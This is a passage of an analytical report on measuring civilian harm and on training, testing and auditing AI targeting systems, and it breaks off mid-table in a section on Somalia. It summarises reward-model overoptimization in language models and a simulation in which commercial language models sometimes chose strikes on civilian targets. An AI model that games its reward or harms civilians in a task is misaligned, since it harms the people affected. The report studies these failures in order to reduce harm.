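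Displacement can also hide deaths. If 20,000 of the 100,000 water users leave at the start of the 90 days, the remaining 80,000 would suffer 144 deaths at the higher rate of 0.20 per 10,000 people per day. That would seem to be only nine more than the 135 originally expected among all 100,000, although the death rate has risen by a third. People who arrive from elsewhere can create the opposite error by adding deaths that the strike didn't cause.

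The most basic problem in estimating this harm is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the strike. Comparing cities that lost a substation with cities that didn't can give a biased estimate, because forces don't choose targets at random. The cities they attack may be closer to the front or already short of food, so a model's estimate of the harm from losing power could include harm from those conditions. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias.

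Learned models would be more likely to succeed at predicting the earlier links in the chain from a strike to civilian deaths, such as how long a power outage lasts. Storms and equipment failures cause many outages in peacetime, and utilities record the length of each one, so a developer could collect far more independent cases of power loss than of wartime cholera. Such a model would still need testing in war, where repairs may take much longer, and analysts would have to estimate the resulting deaths separately.

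### Which indirect harm a commander must foresee

Proportionality depends on the harm an attack is expected to cause, and lawyers increasingly agree that this includes some indirect harm. They disagree about how far along the chain of consequences a commander has to look.

UNIDIR, citing the ICRC, says the law sets no distance or time limit on the indirect harm an attacker must consider. The test is whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The 45 deaths among the water users would count if a reasonable commander could have expected them from the information available, even though they happened over three months and in other districts.

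The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes a narrower view of which harm counts in judging proportionality. Under the manual, commanders must generally weigh the immediate or direct harm that foreseeably results from an attack, but they can leave out remote harm. They must still consider deaths expected very soon after an attack on a power plant because a connected hospital loses electricity. The manual excludes remote harm partly because it is hard to predict and other people's actions may prevent it or make it worse. It adds that the party in control of the civilians has the main responsibility for protecting them.

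Under both positions, therefore, patients who die when a strike cuts the power to their ventilators would count. The positions could differ on the water users, because "very soon" has no fixed length and patients in Kosti were reaching hospital about four days after the attack. A US lawyer could argue that the deaths there were close enough to count, or that they depended on too many later events, such as whether anyone brought fuel. Under the ICRC's test, such events matter only if they made the deaths hard to foresee.

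Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* lists the treatment of indirect harm among the parts of the manual that the Pentagon could revise to better reflect international law. Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* gives Aleppo, Syria, as a case in which the duty to consider such harm seems clear. The city lies in a dry area and drew its drinking water through aqueducts from a station outside the city. A commander attacking military targets near that station had to consider the effect on the city's water as well as the damage to the station.

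The manual's point about prediction is reasonable for effects such as lost jobs or schooling years later. It is weaker for disease after the loss of water, because doctors have understood the mechanism for more than a century and commanders had warnings from both Iraq and Kosti. A harm can also be foreseeable without being measurable afterwards. A survey of 3,000 people could not detect 45 excess deaths among 100,000, but a commander who knows that the pumps have no generators could still expect people to die. UNIDIR similarly says that a study's time and distance limits have no legal implications.

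Network models could change what harm counts as foreseeable. A commander whose software forecasts ten days without water can hardly claim later that the shortage was unforeseeable. Geairon argues that such tools raise the level of care that the existing rules demand. But in practice, commanders could take less care if they treat a forecast of no harm as proof of safety when the model has no data on the water pumps.

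## Using harm assessments to train targeting systems

No public source seems to describe a fielded targeting system that was trained on records of civilian harm. Such a system could exist, because armed forces keep most details of their software secret. But the tools that companies and officials have publicly described work differently, and the records needed for this training are poor.

Palantir's Target Workbench is typical of the known tools. An engineer at the company explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that its optional AI scans data for signs that civilians or civilian infrastructure are at risk. Users confirm or reject each detection and can then add it to their collateral damage checks. Software like this has to recognise people in data such as images, which a reviewer can often check by looking, but it doesn't have to predict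 whether a strike will kill anyone.

To train a targeting system on the outcomes of strikes, a developer would have to link each strike's planning file to what happened afterwards. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that computer vision had helped to find them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military could not tell whether AI had played a part in his death, and the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed did not examine the technology used to choose targets. A developer could still use such assessments to train a model that predicts harm, but not to teach a recommendation system which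 of its own recommendations had gone wrong.

### A price or a limit

Suppose a system gives every possible strike a military value, V, and an expected number of civilian deaths, H. A developer could include harm in the training objective as a penalty:

score = V − λH

The number λ (lambda) is the amount of military value subtracted from a strike's score for each expected death. For example, one strike might have a value of 10 and two expected deaths, and another a value of 6 and half an expected death. If λ is 1, they score 8 and 5.5, so the system ranks the deadlier strike higher. If λ is 3, they score 4 and 4.5, so it ranks the less deadly strike higher.

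A penalty on expected civilian deaths does not rule out any strike, because a high enough target value can outweigh it. If λ, the penalty per expected death, is 3, the system would accept 100 expected deaths to strike a target valued above 300. The number of deaths it accepts also depends on how analysts score targets. If a headquarters told its staff to double every target value, the system would accept twice as many deaths for the same target, even with λ unchanged.

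The developer could instead set a limit on the chance of harming civilians, such as 5%, and have the system look for the most valuable strike within that limit. No military advantage would justify an exception. However, the system would give no weight to differences in risk below the limit, so it would treat a 0.1% chance of harm the same as a 4.9% chance. The limit also ignores how many people might die. It would allow a strike with a 4% chance of killing 100 people, but not one with a 10% chance of killing one person.

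Limiting the total harm of a campaign leads back to a price. Suppose a force can choose among three strikes:

| Strike | Value | Expected deaths | Value per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the force caps total expected deaths at four, its best choice is A and B. A penalty with λ at 2.5 leads to the same choice, because A and B score above zero and C scores below it. A commander who sets only the cap has therefore also given each death a weight of between two and three units of value, perhaps without noticing.

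A limit on expected harm and a penalty for it both fit the law poorly. Attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce harm even when they expect little of it, but a limit does not train the system to reduce harm that is already below it. A penalty does, but it gives harm the same weight in every strike, whereas the legal test is whether the harm would be excessive in the circumstances. A developer could combine the two by applying a penalty below a fixed limit, but would still have to choose the size of each.

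### Arkin's governor and adaptor

The best-known design for a machine that reacts to the harm it has done seems to have run only in simulation. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed it with funding from the US Army Research Office. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes its two main parts, both meant for an armed robot that chooses and attacks targets by itself.

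The "ethical governor" checks each attack before the robot carries it out. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty, no rule may forbid the attack, and the rules of engagement must require it. The governor then searches for a combination of weapon and firing position that is likely to destroy the target with little collateral damage. If every combination would cause too much collateral damage for a target of that importance, the governor blocks the attack.

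In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a protected cultural site. It would have done the same with no civilians present, so the test shows that the governor can apply a rule about places but leaves open whether it can weigh civilian lives. In another scenario from the same project, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a firing position that spared both buildings but put the people in the taxi at risk. It allowed the attack because its designers had decided that a target of that importance could justify some collateral damage, which in effect meant that the limit on harm rose with the value of the target.

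After an attack, the "ethical adaptor" compares the governor's forecast of harm with the harm that the robot or nearby troops observe, and adds to a running score. Arkin and colleagues call this score guilt, though they stress that the robot doesn't feel any. As the score rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

In the published simulation, a drone bombed an enemy unit after forecasting no harm to civilians. Ground forces then found that two civilians had died, and the drone detected a badly damaged building. The designers had assigned one point to each civilian casualty, 50 to each step by which casualties exceeded the permitted level, and 25 to each step of excess damage to buildings. They multiplied the total by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance:

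0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That was enough for the adaptor to disable the drone's bombs. The drone then attacked with missiles and again harmed more civilians than it had forecast. Its score reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The drone could still conduct surveillance, but only an operator's override or a review after the mission could rearm it.

The simulation shows that the mechanism works as programmed. Arkin and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary and the test a proof of concept. The scenario doesn't compare missions with and without the adaptor, so it can't show how many lives the adaptor would save. The design also requires the robot to tell fighters from civilians, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledged was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

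The weights make the adaptor respond much more to whether deaths were unexpected than to how many there were. Twenty civilian casualties that the target's importance permitted would add 15 points (0.75 × 20), while the two unexpected deaths added 39, excluding the damaged building. This is a reasonable way to detect that forecasts have started to fail, but it is a poor measure of harm. On a mission of high importance, the multiplier falls to 0.5, and the same two deaths and damaged building add only 38.5 points. The score also depends on who observes the strike. If no ground forces had been nearby, the drone might have registered only the building, for 18.75 points.

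The adaptor restricts a robot for the rest of one mission, but the robot learns nothing from this for the next. Arkin and colleagues planned a component that would use reviews to add new prohibitions, but had not built it. They also suggested that a future system could learn the weights. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback" on whether the Pentagon will use it. He later worked on a method for judging whether an autonomous weapon is legally and ethically ready for use. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, presents this method as a way to reduce civilian harm.

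### Strikes that never happened

A developer training a model on real outcomes would have data only for strikes that a force carried out. Commanders reject or postpone many proposed strikes because they look dangerous, so the most dangerous ones tend to be missing from the training data.

Suppose planners propose 200 strikes near schools. Of these, 150 would take place on school days, each with a 40% chance of harming civilians. The other 50 would take place on holidays, when the chance is 2%. Reviewers reject all the school-day strikes and approve the rest, and one of the 50 approved strikes harms civilians. A model trained on those 50 strikes, without information about school days, would estimate the risk near schools at 2%, while the average risk across all 200 proposals is 30.5%. The model's estimate is too low because the reviewers kept the most dangerous strikes out of its training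 data. If a force then relied on the model instead of the reviewers, it would start to approve strikes that the reviewers used to reject.

Giving the model data on which days are school days wouldn't solve the problem, because its training data would include no strikes on those days. The model would have to extrapolate from other cases.

Statisticians sometimes correct for this kind of selection by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be selected. If reviewers approve one school-day strike in 50, the developer can count that strike 50 times, so that it also represents the 49 they rejected. A single chance outcome then has a large effect on the model. If reviewers never approve such strikes, the developer has no cases to weight. A bank can learn about the borrowers it usually turns down by lending to a few of them at random, but a military force can't lawfully carry out dangerous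 strikes to improve its data.

The developer could use the planners' own forecasts to fill in the missing data for rejected strikes. These forecasts are reasonable substitutes, but the model would learn to copy them, including any mistakes about who was in the building.

### Harm that nobody records

Uneven recording creates a different problem, because it affects the strikes that did happen. Suppose 10% of strikes harm civilians, in towns and villages alike. Investigators detect 60% of the cases in towns, where there are hospitals, journalists and phone networks, but only 10% of those in villages. If nobody files a false report, then:

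recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

Suppose 10% of strikes harm civilians in both towns and villages, but assessments record 60% of the harmful strikes in towns and only 10% of those in villages. The labels will then show harm from 6% of town strikes (0.1 × 0.6) and 1% of village strikes (0.1 × 0.1). A model that fits these labels perfectly will rate village strikes as one-sixth as risky as town strikes, although the true risk is the same. It can learn this pattern from road density or night-time lighting even if the data doesn't identify villages.

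With a limit of 5%, the system would reject every town strike and accept every village strike. A penalty can make it prefer the worse of two strikes. Suppose each harmful strike kills five people and λ is 10. The true expected death toll is 0.5 in both places, but the labels imply 0.3 in the town and 0.05 in the village.

| | Value | Score from the labels | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town target | 3 | 3 − 10 × 0.3 = 0 | 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2 |
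| Village target | 1 | 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4 |

The system would recommend striking the village target, which has less military value than the other target and the same expected toll. On the true figures, neither strike is worth carrying out.

The error can then make recorded harm fall while actual harm stays the same. Suppose a force divides 1,000 strikes equally between towns and villages, then follows the system's advice and shifts to 100 in towns and 900 in villages. The number of strikes that harm civilians stays at 100, but the number recorded as harming civilians falls from 35 to 15, or by 57%. Officers who looked only at the records would conclude that the system was protecting civilians, and retraining it on the new data would repeat the error.

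The gap between official and independent counts of civilian deaths in Somalia shows how much a count depends on who searches and how. Assessments of a single strike may detect almost none of the indirect harm it causes, such as deaths after a power cut stops the supply of clean water. A system trained on recorded deaths could therefore learn to score a strike on an electrical substation as less harmful than one on a barracks with a few civilians living nearby.

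### Searching for the model's mistakes

Even if civilian harm were recorded equally well everywhere, a model's estimates would contain some random error. The error matters more when software uses the estimates to choose among many options, because the option that looks safest is often one whose risk the model has underestimated.

Suppose every possible strike has a true 10% chance of harming civilians, and the model's estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of three percentage points. On average, the lowest of ten estimates will be about 5%, the lowest of 100 about 2.5%, and the lowest of 1,000 about 0.3%. The true risk of the chosen strike is 10% each time, so searching more strikes only increases the error in the lowest estimate. Real strikes differ in their true risk, so a real search would find some that are safer, but part of the apparent reduction in risk would still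 be error.

Researchers have studied this effect in language models. Developers often train these models using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The scores the smaller models gave the answers kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then, with enough optimisation, fell.

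A language model can write an endless variety of answers and may find strange ones that happen to score well. A targeting system that ranks a fixed list of sites has fewer chances to find such errors in the scoring. It has more if it can also choose the hour, weapon and direction of attack, because each combination is another option with its own error. The experiment measured the quality of text, so it can't show how soon the same decline would begin in a targeting system. The warning sign would probably be the same, with estimated harm continuing to fall while the results of independent checks stopped improving.

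### Late labels and reasons to record less

Labels can take a year or more to arrive. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died in February 2024. The Pentagon's letter of condolence to his family is dated 29 January 2025, and according to Airwars the public admission came that summer. With delays that long, the 40-day air campaign against Iran in 2026 would have ended long before a system could learn from the labels.

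Delay also makes recent methods look safer than old ones. Suppose 10% of strikes harm civilians and a force eventually records half of the cases, at an even pace over the year after each strike. Strikes from a year ago would have a recorded harm rate of 5%, while those from three months ago would have a rate of 1.25%. If the force had introduced a new way of choosing targets three months ago, a model trained on these records would estimate that it had reduced harm by 75%. The developer can avoid this by leaving out strikes less than a year old, but the training data would then not show how the force fights now.

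Once recorded harm affects what a force may do, people also have a reason to record less of it. If 10% of strikes harm civilians and investigators find 30% of those cases, the recorded rate is 3%. A unit can halve that rate by halving either the share of strikes that harm civilians or the share of cases that investigators find. Finding fewer cases is usually easier and may not require dishonesty. A busy office can answer fewer emails from families, or ask for more proof before it accepts a report.

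The ethical adaptor would give soldiers a reason not to report civilian deaths. Criticism from friendly troops raises the robot's guilt score, and a high enough score disarms the robot. Soldiers who depended on its fire would know that reporting dead civilians might leave them without its support in the next fight.

Bad data of this kind has a precedent. During the Vietnam War, the US military used a computerised programme called the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure progress in bringing villages under government control. Dorsey (2026) recounts in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that subjective inputs and manipulated data undermined the system. Its figures weren't used to train software, but the people who supplied them could have had similar reasons to skew them.

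### Testing the remedies

The simplest way to correct for uneven recording is to divide each recorded rate by its detection rate. This gives 10% for both towns (6% ÷ 0.6) and villages (1% ÷ 0.1), removing the false difference between them.

Correcting for undetected cases works only if the developer knows the detection rates. If she believes that investigators find 20% of village cases when they find 10%, she will estimate the risk at 5% instead of 10%. She could estimate detection rates from the overlap between military and civilian lists of incidents, but the estimates will be too high if both groups tend to miss the same villages. Detection also varies with the size of the incident, since a strike that kills 40 people is harder to overlook than one that kills one person.

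Small samples are also a problem because dividing by a small detection rate magnifies chance variation, even though it removes the bias on average. Out of 100 village strikes, investigators would record about one harmful strike on average. There is a 37% chance that they would record none, which would make the corrected estimate zero. One recorded case would give an estimate of 10%, and two would give 20%.

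A developer could instead sort strikes into three groups: those where investigators found harm, those where they looked properly and found none, and those that nobody properly investigated. Training the model only on the first two groups would prevent a strike on a village that nobody examined from counting as harmless.

Training a model only on investigated strikes can also overstate the risk to civilians. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 village strikes, 100 of which harm civilians. If investigators look only where relatives complain, they might examine 20 strikes and find harm in ten. A model trained on those 20 would estimate the risk at 50% instead of 10%. Training on investigated strikes works much better if the force picks which strikes to investigate at random. A thorough investigation of 100 random village strikes would find about ten harmful ones, with a 95% confidence interval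 of roughly 5% to 18%. That estimate is imprecise but unbiased, and the developer could also use the sample to check the detection rate. Random selection is difficult in practice because the villages where investigators find the least are often the hardest to reach.

The developer also has to decide what the system should do when it has no data. If it treats an unknown risk as zero, the three labels achieve nothing. It could instead refer such strikes to a person and state that nobody has properly examined similar ones, but this helps only if the person has time to find out more.

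A more cautious design uses harm estimates only as a veto. The model may remove a strike from the list or send it to a senior officer, but a low estimate never moves a strike up the list. This removes most of the direct reward for choosing strikes whose risk has been underestimated. If the model misses a danger, planners are no worse off than without the model, provided they check as carefully as before.

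A veto doesn't correct uneven labels, however. A 5% limit would still remove all the town strikes, which have an apparent risk of 6%, and keep all the village strikes, which have an apparent risk of 1%. If the force then replaced the removed strikes with more targets from the same list, it would shift its strikes to the villages, just as it did under the penalty. The veto protects people only if the force accepts carrying out fewer strikes.

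The training data a model needs also depends on what it learns to detect. The alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed, such as a warning that new vehicles have appeared beside a building, don't require records of who died. A developer can train a model to give these alerts using images with the vehicles labelled, and can test it on a range or in a city at peace. Such labels are cheaper, faster and easier to check than casualty records. They leave out everyone the camera can't see, but they are a much sounder basis for training than the absence of a report of harm.

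### Can software judge proportionality?

All these remedies are meant to improve the estimate of harm. Dorsey's objection would apply even if the estimate were perfect, because knowing how many civilians a strike will kill doesn't determine whether that number is excessive.

Her argument starts with the order of the legal duties, in which constant care to spare civilians and feasible precautions come first and proportionality is a final safeguard for harm that remains unavoidable. A system that begins by weighing civilian deaths against military value may treat those deaths as given, when a commander should first have asked how to avoid them.

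The law leaves it to the judgement of a reasonable commander whether civilian harm is "excessive". Dorsey argues that this judgement covers displacement, mental harm and lost livelihoods as well as deaths, and that turning it into a calculation gives more weight to whatever is easy to count. She also expects numbers to influence the people who see them. A commander who reads a forecast of ten casualties may adjust up or down from ten, even after new information has made the forecast worthless. Over time, officers who mostly approve a machine's output could lose the skill to question it, and civilian harm could come to seem normal.

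An article summarised in the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality* calls systems that recommend a verdict on proportionality "not fit for purpose", because the way they produce their output is very different from legal assessment. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that military AI makes the law of targeting itself more mechanical.

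A simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) illustrates these critics' concern about computing such judgements. In it, a planner and an AI system assess a cyberattack that targets air defences in a coastal city but could also cut hospital data links. The model's proportionality score stays slightly above zero for the first half hour. The planner's trust in the AI then collapses, the AI loses authority, and the military advantage in the model drops below zero because it partly depends on that authority. But a planner's trust in a program doesn't change how important an enemy's air defences are. The simulation is mainly a study of teamwork, and it uses starting values chosen by the researchers and no records of real harm. Someone who saw only the score could easily mistake it for a judgement about the attack.

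*Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes a program that assesses the relative evil of two courses of action. In discussing the program's limits, the paper notes that simple inputs make it easier to use but its output less reliable, a trade-off that would affect any such tool.

Casualty figures are more useful for judging a force over time than as a legal test of proportionality, and hardly anyone seems to defend a fixed number of deaths as that test. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies proposes that states set goals for reducing harm and try to match their own best past performance. His benchmarks focus on good practice, with figures as one possible measure.

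He argues that a force can cause avoidable deaths even when every planner obeys the law. If poor supply management leaves a unit without high-resolution video, for example, its planners may lawfully rely on blurrier images and miss a family in the courtyard. The law requires only what was feasible for those planners, so reviewing each strike separately might never reveal the supply problem. A rise in harm across many strikes could prompt someone to investigate how supplies are managed.

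Numbers can also expose inconsistency. Margulies notes that large organisations often ignore wide variation in how their staff decide similar cases. If one commander approves 30 of 100 similar strikes and another approves 70, the difference needs explaining, even though no formula can determine who is right. Under the case-by-case judgement that Dorsey wants to protect, such differences can go unnoticed for years if nobody compares the cases.

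Dorsey and Margulies hold fairly similar positions on measurement. Dorsey wants forces to measure the same kinds of harm before and after each strike and use the comparison to improve later decisions. Margulies doesn't call for using a machine to judge a single attack. According to a 2018 report quoted by Defense Daily, the US method for estimating collateral damage had "never been calibrated with real world data", which would give both reason to worry.

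Dorsey's argument is strongest against a system that gives civilian harm the same weight in every strike or tells a commander that an attack is proportionate, and weaker against including harm in software at all. A system that ranks possible targets by military value affects which ones a commander will see. If its objective omits civilian harm, its developer has in effect set λ, the weight on that harm, to zero. No commander made that choice, and one who reviews only the top of the list may never learn of the safer options further down. A government that fields such a system could at least require a named official to choose the weight or the limit on civilian harm, and to defend that choice as a commander has to defend a strike.

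## Testing and auditing targeting systems by the harm they cause

If a government makes a named official responsible for how heavily a targeting system weighs civilian harm, that official needs a way to find out what the system does in practice. Developers can test the system on invented cases before anyone uses it, which is quick but leaves out much of what goes wrong in war. After a force has used the system, auditors can compare its recommendations with the harm that followed. This requires data from more strikes than most campaigns include, and logs that forces may keep secret or never make.

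### Scoring language models by simulated casualties

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how readily three commercial language models choose to strike civilians. In each run of the simulation, one model played six unnamed countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, it chose three actions at a time from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets, and the rest included diplomacy and cyber operations. Each model completed 30 runs, ten each with the conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

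Every dual-use or civilian target had a fixed number of simulated civilian casualties, which Drinkall calculated by averaging the casualties from three real attacks in the past decade. A bridge counted as 5, a power facility as 10, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 | About 2 in 3 |
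| Civilian targets struck per run (95% interval) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) |
| Dual-use targets struck per run | 16.83 | 14.77 | 17.43 |
| Simulated casualties per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o all sometimes attacked places that the law protects outright, and their choices became more harmful as the conflict went on. A test that asks a model a single short question could miss this increase in harm. The intervals are wide, so although Llama clearly struck civilian targets more often than Gemini, GPT-4o's rate was not clearly different from either. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets.

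Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. Nobody tested human officers in the same crisis, so it is unknown whether they would have done better. The models were commercial versions not adapted for military use, and by late 2026 their makers had released much newer ones.

The average number of casualties per strike can also mislead, because it can fall while total casualties rise. A model that bombs one hospital has an average of 210. If it also bombs 20 bridges, causing 100 more casualties, its average falls to about 15 (310 ÷ 21). Drinkall also reports the number of strikes, which helps to expose this.

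The benchmark also leaves out delayed harm and harm from misidentified targets, both of which matter in real strikes. The score of 10 for a power facility comes from casualties in past attacks, so it wouldn't cover people who fall ill weeks later because their water pumps have stopped. The list of actions also correctly identifies a hospital as a hospital, but a real target file may be wrong. A model that never chose a school in the test could get a perfect score and still recommend striking the school in Minab, because the school's file described a military facility.

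### Testing people and software together

Companies mostly test language models to compare them with competitors' models or to show what they can do. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or support for military decisions. They also argue that evaluators should examine the whole system in which people use the model, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the time allowed for each decision, instead of testing the model alone.

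When software helps reviewers find misidentified targets, testing the software alone can't show whether the reviewers still check the files it hasn't flagged. Suppose trainers hide 100 misidentified targets in a large set of files. Reviewers working alone catch 70 of them, and the software alone flags 80. If the two make unrelated mistakes and the reviewers check every file carefully, together they will catch 94 (100 − 100 × 0.3 × 0.2). If the reviewers check only the files that the software flags, they will catch at most 80. The software's own score is 80 in both cases.

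Measuring speed is a poor substitute for this kind of test. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon claims that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and Shoker and Dorsey note that it doesn't show whether the information became more accurate. Trainers could have measured accuracy in the same exercise by planting a few outdated maps.

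A narrower test is whether a model recognises protected emblems. An article in Just Security warns that the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, along with humanitarian markings such as those of the United Nations, seem to be missing from the training data of military models or treated as background noise. As a result, developers don't run this test. It would be fairly easy, since examiners can photograph painted roofs and vehicles from many heights and angles, in dust, in shadow and at night. A model would have to recognise the emblem in about 300 independent images in a row before examiners could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Most homes and schools carry no emblem, though, so a model could pass and still endanger most civilians.

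Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove, before deploying a system, that it can operate within the law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further, calling for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states put safeguards in place. It warns that simulations and field tests reveal only some of the ways a system fails, and that data from one conflict may not apply well to another.

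Given that warning, full proof is hard to demand, because no test could provide it. A force could more realistically show that its staff, working at wartime pace, miss no more planted errors with the software than without it. This test would detect software that makes staff miss more errors, but it would not prove that working with or without the software is lawful.

### Logging what happened

Auditing targeting software after use requires knowing what it contributed to each strike. US Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part in the 2024 killing in Iraq of the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

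A useful log would cover several steps.

| What the force logs | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The software version, the data it used and the date of each item | Whether an error came from the model or from an old record |
| Every recommendation, including those that people rejected | Whether reviewers were quietly removing dangerous targets |
| What the reviewer saw and changed, and how long it took | Whether the reviewer had a fair chance of catching the error |
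| The forecast of civilian harm at the moment of approval | Whether the forecast was reasonable on the facts then available |
| A strike number that later harm assessments also use | Which recommendation led to which deaths |

Without the record of changes, an auditor can blame or credit the wrong party. Suppose a system recommends striking the substation by day, with a forecast of five casualties in the apartment block, and an officer moves the strike to the night, when the forecast is ten. If ten people are hurt, the software wasn't responsible for the extra five. Wrongly crediting the system is more dangerous. If reviewers reject every target it misidentifies, the remaining strikes will have good results, and a headquarters that looks only at those results may decide it needs fewer reviewers.

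*Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

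This would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy, because there was a vehicle. An auditor would want to know what information the software gave the commander about the vehicle, and why he thought it was a threat.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

With a good log, an auditor can check whether the forecasts were right on average. If a system gives each of 300 strikes a 2% chance of harming civilians, about six should harm them. If 15 do, chance is a poor explanation, because accurate forecasts would lead to 15 or more such strikes in only about one in 800 audits of this size.

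An auditor generally adds up the forecast probabilities and compares the total with the number of harmful strikes. This works best when done separately for low and high forecasts and for different kinds of target, because a system that overstates the danger in villages and understates it in cities can have an accurate total even though its forecasts are wrong almost everywhere.

Investigators then have to find out why the forecasts failed. An analyst may have listed a civilian building as military, displaced families may have been staying in a block with few registered residents, or a strike may have set off a store of ammunition. These cases look alike in a spreadsheet, but the first calls for a better database, the second for longer surveillance and the third for a different choice of weapon.

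When harm goes unrecorded, a forecast that is too low can appear too high. Suppose a system forecasts civilian harm in 2% of strikes, the true rate is 4%, and investigators find 30% of the harmful strikes. The records will show harm in 1.2% of strikes, so an auditor will conclude that the forecast is too high when it is actually half the true rate. Auditors therefore have to investigate a random sample of strikes that drew no complaints, as well as strikes with unexpected deaths, to learn how much harm the records miss.

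### How many strikes an audit needs

To find out whether a system makes harm more or less common, an auditor has to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not. Suppose that 2% of strikes without the system harm civilians and 4% of strikes with it do. The number of strikes needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

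Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the system made no difference, the audit would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the audit's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the auditor needs about 1,140 strikes in each group.

If investigators find only 30% of harmful strikes, the recorded rates fall to 0.6% and 1.2%, and the auditor needs about 3,900 strikes in each group. In both calculations, the auditor would expect about 23 recorded harmful strikes in one group and 46 in the other, so an audit needs around 70 well-documented cases in total. Better investigation is one way to reach that number without more strikes.

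| Rates the auditor wants to tell apart | Share of harmful strikes found | Strikes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | All | About 1,140 |
| 2% and 4% | 30% | About 3,900 |
| 2% and 2.5% | All | About 13,800 |

Few campaigns include nearly enough strikes for this comparison. DeCamp (2026) reported in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December. At that rate, filling one group of 1,140 strikes would take about 10 years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 37 incidents since 2007 in which the evidence of civilian deaths was fair or US forces had confirmed them. The US forces' own count had only five, so an auditor who relied on official findings would have very few incidents to compare.

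The 2026 war with Iran had enough strikes for a study of how AI targeting affects civilian harm, but probably no usable comparison group. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says the US made 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them. The few made without it may have differed in other ways, for example because they were urgent strikes to protect troops.

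The formula also assumes that the strikes are independent and that investigators search equally hard in both groups. Strikes that rely on the same faulty map tend to go wrong together, which raises the number of strikes needed. If investigators found 30% of harmful strikes in one group and 60% in the other, the second group would appear to cause harm twice as often even if the true rates were equal. A larger sample would not correct this error, and would make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

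If a system forecasts that 2% of strikes will harm civilians and the true rate is 4%, a smaller audit of about 480 strikes can still detect the difference, provided investigators find every case. Thoroughly investigating even a single strike can expose a specific fault, such as a database that nobody updates, although it can't show how common the fault is.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study of Somalia is the closest thing to a public before-and-after test. Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The US military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so Shabibi compared all alleged US strikes in Airwars' records from the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

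| | Two years before | Two years after |
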